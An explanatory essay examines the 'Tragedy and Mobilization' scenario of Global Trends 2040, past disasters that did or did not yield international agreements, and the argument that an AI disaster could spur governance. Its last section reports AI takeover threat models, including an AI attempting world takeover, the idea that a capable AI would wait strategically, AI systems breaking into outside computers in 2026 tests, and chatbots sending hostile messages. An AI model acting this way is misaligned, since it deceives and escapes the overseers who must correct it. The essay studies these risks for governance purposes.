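# The "Tragedy and Mobilization" scenario of Global Trends 2040 and cooperation after disasters

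## The scenario and how it unfolds

"Tragedy and Mobilization" is one of five scenarios in *Global Trends 2040*, a March 2021 report by the US National Intelligence Council. In the scenario, a worldwide famine strikes in the early 2030s. Governments fall, a youth movement presses for environmental reform, and by 2040 the European Union and China lead a coalition that is remaking international institutions to focus on food, health and the environment.

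The scenario rests on a common idea in politics, that states that refuse to work together in ordinary times will do so after a bad enough disaster. Crisis-driven cooperation here means agreements or institutions that states create because of a disaster and would not otherwise have created at that time. The scenario is useful for examining this idea because it sets out the steps between the disaster and the new institutions, most of them with dates, so a reader can question each step separately.

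### The council and its reports

The National Intelligence Council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. It writes strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. Starting in 1997, it also published an unclassified report every four years that looked about two decades ahead. *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, was the seventh. According to its *Foreword*, the report is mainly for policymakers drafting national security strategy early in a new administration, though the Council also hoped to reach the public abroad.

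Global Trends 2040 has three layers, with less confidence at each. The first covers demographics, environment, economics and technology, where existing data allow reasonable projections. The second covers the responses of societies, states and the international system, which are harder to project because they depend on human choices. The third combines the largest remaining uncertainties into five scenarios. Each is a plausible story about the future, meant to prepare decision-makers rather than to predict. The aim was "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities", and the report attaches no odds to any of the five. It describes itself as the council's own perspective, not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies or US policy. Because "Tragedy and Mobilization" is not a prediction, events cannot refute it simply by turning out differently. Readers can still assess its causal claims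 that one development would plausibly lead to the next.

Reviewers in 2021 discussed the report as a whole rather than this scenario. Stewart Patrick, a scholar of international institutions, called it "a harrowing read" in his weekly column for World Politics Review, which the Council on Foreign Relations excerpted as *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021). He highlighted its picture of a more chaotic and divided world in which rivalry between the United States and China sets the limits of cooperation. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a commentary that used the report to question whether present-day governance works at all. The fifth scenario, which describes institutional renewal, is an outlier in a report subtitled "A More Contested World".

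There has been no eighth edition. In August 2025 ODNI, then under Director Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the council that wrote the series. According to its fact sheet, Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards and served a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* cites a New York Times report in which former officials said instead that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. The columnist Paul Pillar objected in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had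 correctly raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

The council itself survived. It helped to prepare ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but that document looks mainly one year ahead. Gabbard left ODNI, the council's parent office, in June, and on 28 July her acting successor, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 per cent staff reduction, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). Jay Clayton took over in August and began undoing some of his predecessors' decisions, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), citing NBC News, reported that by November he was asking some dismissed employees to come back. None of this reporting mentions a return of Global Trends.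 A revival would also need staff, and Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) described the CIA as reluctant to lend the council any.

### Five futures for 2040

The five scenarios are these:

- **Renaissance of Democracies:** the United States and its allies lead a resurgence of open democracies, helped by fast technological progress.
- **A World Adrift:** major powers largely ignore international rules, the richer economies slow down, and China leads without dominating the world.
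- **Competitive Coexistence:** the United States and China trade heavily while competing for leadership, and the risk of major war is low.
- **Separate Silos:** globalisation breaks down and states retreat into economic and security blocs.
- **Tragedy and Mobilization:** a global food catastrophe leads to a reforming coalition under the EU and China.

ODNI's *Scenarios for 2040* bases its five scenarios on three questions about how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. In the first three scenarios, the challenges worsen gradually and US-China rivalry largely defines international relations. The last two begin with a severe global shock, and the rivalry matters less because both powers face larger problems that existing structures are unsuited to handle.

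That reasoning explains why rivalry would recede, but not why cooperation would replace it. Global Trends 2040 evidently does not treat cooperation as inevitable, since under the same heading it includes "Separate Silos", where the shock ends in blocs and self-sufficiency. The difference between the two outcomes must therefore come from later steps in the story.

### From bad harvests to famine

ODNI's *Tragedy and Mobilization* fills only two pages of a report of more than 140, so many of its steps are a single sentence long. In the first step, warmer and more acidic oceans devastate major fisheries already weakened by overfishing, while changes in rainfall depress harvests in key grain-producing areas around the world. The scenario depends on several regions having bad harvests at the same time as the fisheries fail, because imports and stocks can fill the gap when only one region has a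 bad year.

The closest recent evidence of how likely this is comes from a British intelligence assessment on biodiversity loss, released in abridged form in January 2026. *New Environmental Intelligence Assessment Points to ‘Catastrophic’ Security Risks*, a summary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, lists the ecosystems that the British analysts considered critical, including the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the northern boreal forests, the Himalayas, and the coral reefs and mangroves of Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. The analysts judged that each could cross a threshold of stability between 2030 and 2050 and begin to collapse. Collapse takes time, but freshwater shortages and more extreme weather would follow at once, and the analysts thought the effects on food and water could be "catastrophic". The Columbia summary adds that the danger may be greater because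 climate models largely leave out emissions from thawing permafrost and burning forests.

This supports the kind of shock the council imagined, but it gives less support for the date, because the early 2030s are at the very start of the British range. A rainforest crossing its threshold also does not directly imply a wheat shortage. The premise is credible, but the summary gives no probability for a worldwide famine.

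In the scenario, bad weather combines with widespread hoarding, triggered by high food prices, which disrupts the distribution of what food there is and contributes to the famine. The scenario does not specify who hoards. It could be households and traders, and governments do something similar when they ban exports. In either case, people first respond to scarcity by protecting themselves at others' expense. Yet by 2040 the richer countries are funding broad aid programmes and transferring advanced energy technology to poorer ones.

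Global Trends 2040 attributes the reversal to rich countries recognising how rapidly such problems cross borders. This explanation is weak, because a government could recognise the same thing and close its border. The dates suggest a better one. The famine comes in the early 2030s, the decisive elections between 2034 and 2036, and the aid campaign after them. By then, unrest and elections have removed many of the leaders who were in office when the hoarding began. On this reading, solidarity requires new leaders in the countries with food to spare, rather than a change of mind by the old ones. This raises a difficulty that the scenario does not discuss, because the three countries it names as slow to join, Australia, Canada and the United States, are all major grain exporters and so best placed to relieve a famine.

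### From unrest to Green governments

Protests against governments that cannot meet basic needs spread across the world and bring down leaders and regimes. Global Trends 2040 describes only one episode, in Philadelphia, where rumours on social media about bread shortages set off three days of violence in which thousands of people die.

A movement for systemic environmental change grows out of this. Young people who have lived through the COVID-19 pandemic and fear running out of food organise across borders and blame older generations for ruining the planet. They back the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that have been doing relief work, some of which gain a larger worldwide following than the governments that failed. The movement later takes up global health and poverty.

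Hunger could just as well bring nationalists to power on a promise to keep food at home. Global Trends 2040 implies two reasons why this does not happen in the scenario. The first is that NGOs fed people while governments did not, so trust moves to organisations that already work across borders. The second is that people blame an older generation rather than foreigners or migrants. The first reason seems sounder. Blame after a disaster is contested, and a public that riots over a false rumour about bread may well believe a false story about which country caused the shortage.

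The age of the electorate is also a problem. ODNI's one-page overview of *Global Trends 2040* projects a rising median age and rapidly ageing populations in many developed economies. It also describes publics that are increasingly pessimistic and distrustful and that get their information in silos. A movement of the young against the old would have to win elections in countries where the old are a growing share of the voters, which it could do only by persuading many of the people it blames.

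Green parties nonetheless sweep elections in several European countries between 2034 and 2036. The EU then launches a campaign at the United Nations to greatly expand international aid and set a new deadline of 2050 for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN targets on poverty, hunger, health and the environment originally due in 2030. Common EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity, but the scenario does not explain what the other member countries want or what they receive for agreeing.

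### China, the United States and the Human Security Council

China's reasons for joining are the most convincing in the scenario because they are self-interested and don't require its leaders to become environmentalists. The famine has hurt the country badly, and the leadership hopes to calm its major cities. The Communist Party presents its support for the EU effort as a patriotic mission and as the global restructuring it had long advocated.

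But at this point China supports only an aid campaign and a new target date, which require a government to give up little sovereignty. The EU initiative, carried out with developing countries, then leads to the Human Security Council, an international organisation that is open to states and non-state actors and requires much more of them. Members must commit to verifiable action on food, health and environmental security, even where wealthy states and groups find it painful. The council can easily expel those that do not comply, and they then face popular backlash and boycotts, which Global Trends 2040 compares to the Anti-Apartheid Movement against white rule in South Africa. The report places China at the head of the wider coalition but does not state that it joins the council. A government that acts to calm unrest at home would have good reason to hesitate before letting foreign inspectors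 and activists judge its conduct.

Australia, Canada and the United States join the movement slowly, as environmentally focused parties win several elections there. Some domestic groups strongly resist, arguing that their countries are better placed than others to adapt to a changing climate and should look after their own industries and people first. Global Trends 2040 does not say when the United States joins. It also does not explain how an environmental party would gain power there, where two parties have long held nearly every national office, unless one of the two became that party.

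The scenario relies only on expulsion and boycotts for enforcement, and these are weak against a large state. A poor country might lose aid if it were expelled, but the scenario describes no benefit that a large, rich member would miss. Enforcement against such a member therefore depends on the boycott. Consumers can punish a company with a famous brand, and Global Trends 2040 describes a backlash against the holdouts' "products, and brands". Oil, grain and metals are harder to single out because they trade in bulk and change hands on the way to the consumer. Even in South Africa, a mid-sized economy, apartheid lasted some three decades after the British boycott campaign began in 1959. In the scenario, attitudes change worldwide by 2038, two to four years after the European elections.

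Easy expulsion also has a drawback. A body that expels a large polluter upholds its standards but loses its influence over that polluter. If it lets the polluter stay, smaller members learn that the rules are not always enforced. Global Trends 2040 does not specify who verifies compliance or who votes on expulsion, and those clauses would probably take the longest to negotiate.

States and large corporations then focus their investment on technology for food, climate and health, and companies widen their goals to include the interests of employees, suppliers and communities. Artificial intelligence does not appear in the scenario, either as a cause of the disaster or as part of the remedy.

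Even a famine on this scale does not bring universal agreement in the scenario. Russia and some members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, resist, and some communities see the new ethos as a threat to traditional values and patronage. Extremists turn to cyber attacks and terrorism. Iran, Russia and some Gulf Arab states face political movements that threaten a long period of conflict. The resistance from oil-exporting states is among the more realistic parts of the story, since their income depends on the fuels that everyone else has promised to give up.

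### The same council's other disasters

The council had described sudden great-power cooperation before, in "Fusion", the most optimistic of the four scenarios in its *Global Trends 2030* (2012). The scenario begins with India and Pakistan close to war. In a year of drought, Pakistan accuses India of withholding water by refusing to open its dams on the Indus. India detects Pakistani involvement in a plot to blow up the Mumbai stock exchange and mobilises its army. China secretly sends an envoy to Washington with a ceasefire plan, and the two powers take it to the UN Security Council. China offers Pakistan large amounts of aid if it stops retaliating, while the United States and Europe threaten India with massive sanctions if it does not withdraw. The plan works, and the Chinese and American leaders go on to share technology. Agreement on clean energy and food security follows, and reform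 of international institutions comes as "a final stage".

The mechanism in "Fusion" is close to the reverse of the one in "Tragedy and Mobilization". Two leaders who get on well overrule their own officials and cautious domestic constituencies, whereas in the later scenario the public overrules the leaders. The pressure in "Fusion" is also more ordinary, with money for one side and sanctions for the other, from powers able to deliver both. The scenario's weakness, which Global Trends 2030 admits, is that it depends heavily on two people.

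The triggers differ too. The South Asian crisis is a warning shot, meaning an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger clear to the public and to governments. The famine of the 2030s is itself the catastrophe, and cooperation comes after its victims have died. Anyone who expects a warning shot to produce the same political result is making a stronger claim than the one in the 2021 scenario, because a warning shot does much less harm.

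The 2012 report places "Stalled Engines", its most plausible worst case, directly before "Fusion". In this scenario, disaster has the opposite effect. Poor harvests lead more countries to ban food exports, which makes the shortages worse. Then a pandemic spreads from Southeast Asia and kills tens of millions. Rich countries cut themselves off from poor ones, many of the worst-hit areas get no international assistance, and multilateral cooperation stops. This happens even though several million people die in rich countries too.

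The council's scenarios involve similar shocks, but some lead to cooperation and others to closure. One difference between them is whether a powerful state can protect itself by shutting others out. In "Stalled Engines", border controls help the United States, some Europeans and even China get through the pandemic. In a famine, closing its own borders would not feed a country that depends on imported food, as China does to a considerable extent. An exporter can still keep its grain at home, and domestic opponents of reform in Australia, Canada and the United States argue along these lines. The British assessment of 2026, as the Center on Global Energy Policy describes it, similarly concludes that states that can pay for secure supplies and stronger infrastructure will probably do so, those that cannot may have to fend for themselves, and powerful countries will compete over land and water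 as these run short.

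## When past disasters led to agreements between states

Real disasters, like those the council imagined, have sometimes led to cooperation and sometimes to closed borders. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to develop a useful way to analyse such cases. He argued that large changes pass only when three things are true at once: people in power recognise a problem, a workable solution already exists, and the politics favour it, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or new leaders have taken office. The short period when all three hold is called a policy window.

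In Kingdon's account, a disaster may supply only the problem. Specialists have usually worked out the solution years earlier, and someone has to connect it to the new problem before attention fades. Kingdon was describing a single government, but an agreement between states needs policy windows to open in several governments at once, especially if the agreement is binding. A binding agreement is a treaty that, unlike a declaration or voluntary code, creates legal duties for the states that join it.

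### Food crises

Bad harvests in 1972, in the Soviet Union and elsewhere, depleted the world's grain reserves and raised prices sharply. Governments and officials proposed several responses. The director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had already proposed a world food security policy to its members. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1974, Mexico and Bangladesh wanted a world food bank, and officials preparing the World Food Conference suggested a world food authority.

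The conference met in Rome in November 1974, less than a year after the General Assembly called it, and 133 states attended. They declared freedom from hunger an inalienable right, backed a global early warning system and proposed a fund for agricultural development. They promised much less on grain reserves, the most expensive item. Countries were to earmark emergency stocks or money "where possible". A year later FAO members noted that cereal stocks were still well below the minimum for world food security, and by the late 1970s governments had not agreed on a reserve system.

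According to *World Food Conference* (1975), an assessment from that June, the conference's main achievement was the World Food Council, a 36-member ministerial committee that could advise the UN's food agencies but not direct them. The council had effectively stopped working by 1993, and the United Nations (1996) reported that a General Assembly resolution would abolish it and transfer its functions to FAO and the World Food Programme. The agricultural fund still lends to poor farmers. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the solutions both existed in 1974, but the politics favoured only the cheaper solutions.

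When food prices rose in 2007–08, governments protected their own consumers first. Martin and Anderson (2011) explain in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* why this makes a shortage worse. When exporting countries tax or ban grain exports to keep food cheap at home, less grain reaches the world market and the world price rises. Importing countries then cut their tariffs to shield their own consumers, which increases demand and raises the world price further. If every country does this to the same extent, domestic prices end up where they would have been without these measures, and importers pay exporters more. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium to get a better view.

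The world price of rice rose by 127 per cent between 2005 and 2008, and the price of wheat by 114 per cent. Martin and Anderson attribute about 45 per cent of the rice increase and 30 per cent of the wheat increase to export bans and cuts in import barriers. These estimates are rough because they rest on the assumptions that farmers could not raise output in time and that demand responds to price equally in every country. Rice prices rose even though there was no shortage to begin with. The US Department of Agriculture noted in *What’s Behind the Surge in Global Rice Prices?* that the 2007–08 harvest was the largest on record and that global stocks had grown.

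In 2011 the G20 countries set up the Agricultural Market Information System, through which the main producers and traders of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans share data on harvests and stocks. Better data may reduce panic, but the system has no power to stop an export ban. *Export restrictions and food market instability* (Anderson, Martin and Nelgen, 2010) had already recorded the next round of restrictions, in which Russia suspended wheat exports after a drought, the world price rose by more than half, and several neighbours also restricted exports. India banned wheat exports in 2022 and most exports of white rice in 2023. World Trade Organization members did agree in 2022 to a small exception, which exempts food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid from export restrictions.

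### Three nuclear accidents

In March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States overhauled its nuclear regulator, and the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other governments studied the accident, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering voluntary safety reviews. No treaty followed the accident, which harmed no other country and exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself.

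The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the world learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn other countries, and no single country could close that gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had lawyers and engineers whom both Cold War blocs accepted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency could also draft from voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance published in 1984 and 1985. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, states adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance.

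States agreed to these treaties quickly partly because the treaties require so little. The first obliges a state to report an accident whose fallout may cross a border. The second sets out how countries can ask for help, but any state may decline to give it. Neither sets safety standards for reactors or penalises a government that breaks the rules. A treaty on reactor safety did not follow until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

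The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan were rated at the top of the international accident scale, like Chernobyl. States responded with a non-binding IAEA action plan. Much of the fallout drifted over the Pacific, so it did less harm abroad than Chernobyl's had. Treaties on notification and assistance already existed, so there was no gap in the law as obvious as the one after Chernobyl. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to bring old reactors closer to the standard of new ones, but in 2015 the members of the nuclear safety treaty adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

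### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest agreement among these cases, and the one in which a shock played the smallest role. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The UN Environment Programme spent years bringing governments together, and in March 1985 they signed a framework convention to which they could later add limits. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later.

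The ozone hole made the danger vivid, and other obstacles to an agreement were weakening at about the same time. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, saw a market in substitutes and announced its support for international limits in 1986. Secretary of State George Shultz backed a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, brokered the compromises. In Kingdon's terms, Shultz and Tolba were policy entrepreneurs, people who push a prepared solution when the moment is right.

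The protocol also had means of enforcement. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Every state in the world has since joined, and production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98 per cent from their 1990 level. It is hard to say how much of this the hole caused, since talks were already under way, but it probably led governments to a stronger agreement sooner.

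### The financial crisis of 2008

In the 2008 financial crisis, banks failed in the major economies at nearly the same time, which gave their governments similar reasons to act. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) look to past crises for lessons about a future AI crisis. They stress that central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and that officials understood how the panic spread. Governments turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across borders, and regulators agreed on Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold.

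Basel III, the set of bank rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, is not a treaty. Each country writes it into its own law, sometimes late or with changes. The rules have still changed how banks operate in most large financial centres, so a non-binding agreement can matter a good deal when national regulators have power over the firms concerned. Poorer countries had little say in the rules, though the rules affected them too.

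### COVID-19 and the unfinished treaty

COVID-19 is the closest recent match to the scenario's famine in scale. The official death toll is above 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Scientists shared genetic data and produced vaccines quickly, but governments behaved much as they had with rice. Rich countries bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. India, its main supplier, had held back exports when infections surged at home.

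The pandemic also lacked clear attribution, meaning agreement among those who must act on what or who caused the disaster. The fallout in 1986 could be traced to a Soviet reactor, but governments and scientists still disagree over whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The dispute added to mistrust between the United States and China.

In March 2021, leaders from every region, led by the European Council, called for a binding pandemic treaty, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). States amended the International Health Regulations in May 2024. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization (WHO) describes as the world's first. The United States had already left the talks. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates and contains no penalties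 for states that do not comply.

The pandemic agreement is also not yet in force. States left the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that use them would set aside part of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that negotiators needed more time.

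The dispute is over whether the second half of the bargain can be relied on. Kerry Cullinan, who has covered the talks for Health Policy Watch, reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) that nearly every regional bloc that spoke in September wanted contracts with manufacturers. That month, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

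Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that by the ninth round, in November, African countries were proposing to keep pathogen data in national or regional hands until a company signs. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity". WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the World Health Assembly of May 2027, more than six years after the leaders' call. Poorer countries remember who got the vaccines last time, so the hoarding of 2021, rather than the origin of the virus, divides the negotiators and has become an obstacle to the treaty.

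### Five conditions, and how far to trust them

Researchers interested in AI governance have compared the nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and concluded that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives are aligned, and a solution is available. These five conditions fit Kingdon's scheme fairly well, but they add the existing institution, which matters more between states than within one. The following is a rough application of the conditions to all eight cases.

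| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 1972–74 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Declaration, fund, weak council |
| Food, 2007–08 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Shared market data |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two narrow treaties |
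| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary plan |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty with trade measures |
| Finance, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Common standards |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty not yet open for signature |

An institution was present in almost every case, including those where little happened, so it may be necessary but is clearly not enough. Knowing the cause of a disaster seems to matter less than one might expect. The causes of Three Mile Island and Fukushima were clear, but no treaty followed. States signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, though flights over Antarctica supplied the decisive evidence that same month.

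Aligned politics is the condition that best matches the results, but that is partly because observers judge it afterwards. It is of little use for prediction if they can recognise it only once states have agreed. In April 1986, for example, few people would have described relations between Washington and Moscow as favourable to a treaty.

A list of famous cases also tends to leave out disasters that led to no agreement, since people remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because agreements followed. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, led to little international governance, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. States have reached agreements without a disaster too, as in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The researchers who proposed the five conditions concede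 much of this. They chose well-documented cases often cited in debates about AI, left out others such as acid rain and the 1973 oil shock, and call the conditions overlapping and dependent on circumstance.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each of the five conditions matters. But even a biased sample can refute a general rule, and this one refutes the idea that a bad enough disaster is sufficient to produce an agreement. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but its treaty has taken far longer.

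### How the scenario compares

The early part of "Tragedy and Mobilization" matches past events most closely. When food runs short, governments hoard it and ban exports, and both food crises led to new international arrangements. A European-led push for a treaty also has a precedent in the response to COVID-19. China supported the Pandemic Agreement too, and the United States stayed outside, much as it does at first in the scenario.

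The link from unrest to reform is much weaker. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Food Security* (2012), which the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote for the council, lists food riots in 2007–08 in countries including Egypt, Haiti, Cameroon and Yemen. Few of the governments under the most pressure had food to spare. Blame would also be hard to settle. The report's estimates of how far biofuels had pushed up food prices range from 3 to 75 per cent, though they measure different things and later research moved away from the highest. In all eight cases here, sitting governments and international officials made the agreements, without a protest movement first having to win elections across several countries.

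The Human Security Council, with its power to expel members, is the part of the scenario with the least support from past cases. The Montreal Protocol shows that exclusion can work when outsiders lose trade and members receive money, but it covered a small group of chemicals made by relatively few companies. The World Food Council covered a broad subject, had no power, and did not last.

Past experience suggests that a famine would lead to a more modest agreement than the one in the scenario. Chernobyl led to a treaty requiring states to warn each other of nuclear accidents because the lack of one was obvious and a draft was readily available. The equivalent gap in food is the right to ban exports, on which Martin and Anderson found no effective World Trade Organization limits in 2011. A narrow treaty restricting such bans, which the scenario does not include, would be the most likely binding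 result, especially if someone had drafted it before the harvests failed.

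## The argument that an AI disaster would change governments' minds

The idea behind "Tragedy and Mobilization" also appears in debates about AI. Some researchers who expect advanced AI to become dangerous doubt that governments will restrain it in time, and think a serious but survivable disaster could change that. They argue that the danger is abstract at first because the worst harms would come from systems nobody has built yet. A visible disaster would make it concrete. Companies and officials who opposed regulation would then find their position harder to defend, and governments would accept limits they had refused.

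*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments find it hard to justify rules against a technical risk that has not yet hurt anyone. After an accident, advocates can ask them to respond "to demonstrated failures" instead of to a forecast. The post quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The post predates the 2026 agent incidents, in which AI systems under test or in training broke into outside computer systems.

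If the four steps hold in only one country, they lead to national regulation and not to an international agreement.

### How the term entered the debate

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made an early attempt to define an AI warning shot in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2020. He defined it as an event that makes many governments and AI researchers much more worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. To qualify, the event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. His example was an AI about as capable as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it.

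Kokotajlo thought such an event unlikely. He saw only a "very narrow range" of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too capable to fail, and he thought a system within that range would probably realise this and wait. He put the chance that an AI would gamble on a takeover anyway and get part of the way at about 5 per cent.

A participant in the same discussion replied that by this standard there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. He expected smaller failures instead, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo accepted that a series of minor events could persuade sceptics just as well as a single large one, and that such a series was much more likely.

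His definition also included the response, so an event nobody acted on would not count as a warning shot. This makes it impossible to ask whether warning shots work. The writer Gwern raised a related problem in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent users hostile messages. In a passage quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company can easily patch.

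Many early writers on AI safety expected no warning, because they thought an AI would go from apparently harmless to unstoppable very quickly. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons why that view has weakened. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals might act clumsily before it is replaced. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a partial failure is more plausible than it would be for a uniformly capable system.

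### The Chatham House version

Wilkinson and colleagues developed the argument most fully in their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They first explain why governments had not already agreed. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and has little reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most other countries want American or Chinese technology and investment, and are reluctant to risk either by regulating.

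Governments also have far less money and expertise than the companies. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute in 2023, while industry estimates put the large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The companies own most of the evidence about how the models behave, and countries disagree even about basic facts.

A crisis would leave most of these obstacles in place. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, it would raise the cost of doing nothing, shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who normally block them. Whether good rules follow depends on four factors:

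- **Framing:** whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that needs an exceptional response.
- **Legitimate authority:** whether others accept the decisions of the officials or experts who take charge.
- **Existing pathways:** whether laws, forums and emergency procedures are already there to use.
- **Aligned incentives:** whether enough governments and companies want the changes to last after attention moves on.

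Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis would do the most for cooperation if it harmed all the major powers equally, in a field such as finance where experts already have standing and institutions already coordinate. It would do the least if its origin were disputed and a particular country could be blamed. Equal harm is a hard condition for an AI disaster to meet. If the main American AI services all failed at once, work would stop in much of the world, but China relies largely on its own companies and might see an advantage in the failure.

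Based on the four factors, they recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, with a fixed core and optional parts that can be matched to the crisis. The drafts should include "red lines", agreed limits that trigger a response when crossed. As a precedent, they cite the Montreal Protocol's amendment on HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. The United States led the drafting years before governments were ready to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. No disaster preceded the Kigali decision, though, so it is better evidence that drafting in advance helps than that a crisis does.

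They also want national AI safety institutes to have formal emergency roles, with teams of experts from allied countries ready to investigate. Joint investigations would help countries agree on the cause of a disaster. Governments would define in advance what triggers their emergency powers, and those powers would be subject to courts and public scrutiny. Governments would also set up private channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Developers would build in ways to shut systems down and would share information about failures.

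Much of this can go ahead without an agreement between the United States and China, but the treaty drafts are harder. Wilkinson and colleagues write that states must settle the key obligations and the general approach to compliance in the first draft, but can postpone the difficult questions of enforcement and burden-sharing. Negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement postponed their hardest question to an annex, which has held up the whole treaty since. A draft AI treaty could fail in the same way, and the rivalry that blocks a treaty today also gives states a reason not to help write one. A narrow text, such as a duty to report an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, would avoid more of these disputes.

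### Eight criteria and two disasters

Researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for judging in advance whether a disaster would work as a warning. They count a warning as successful only if it leads to action that would prevent a catastrophe. The table applies the criteria to two of their examples and roughly follows their reasoning.

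| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given what we know now | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | People notice it and it makes an impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Its effects come within a short time | Yes | Doubtful |
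| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Unlikely | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Response available | A workable policy is ready and has advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

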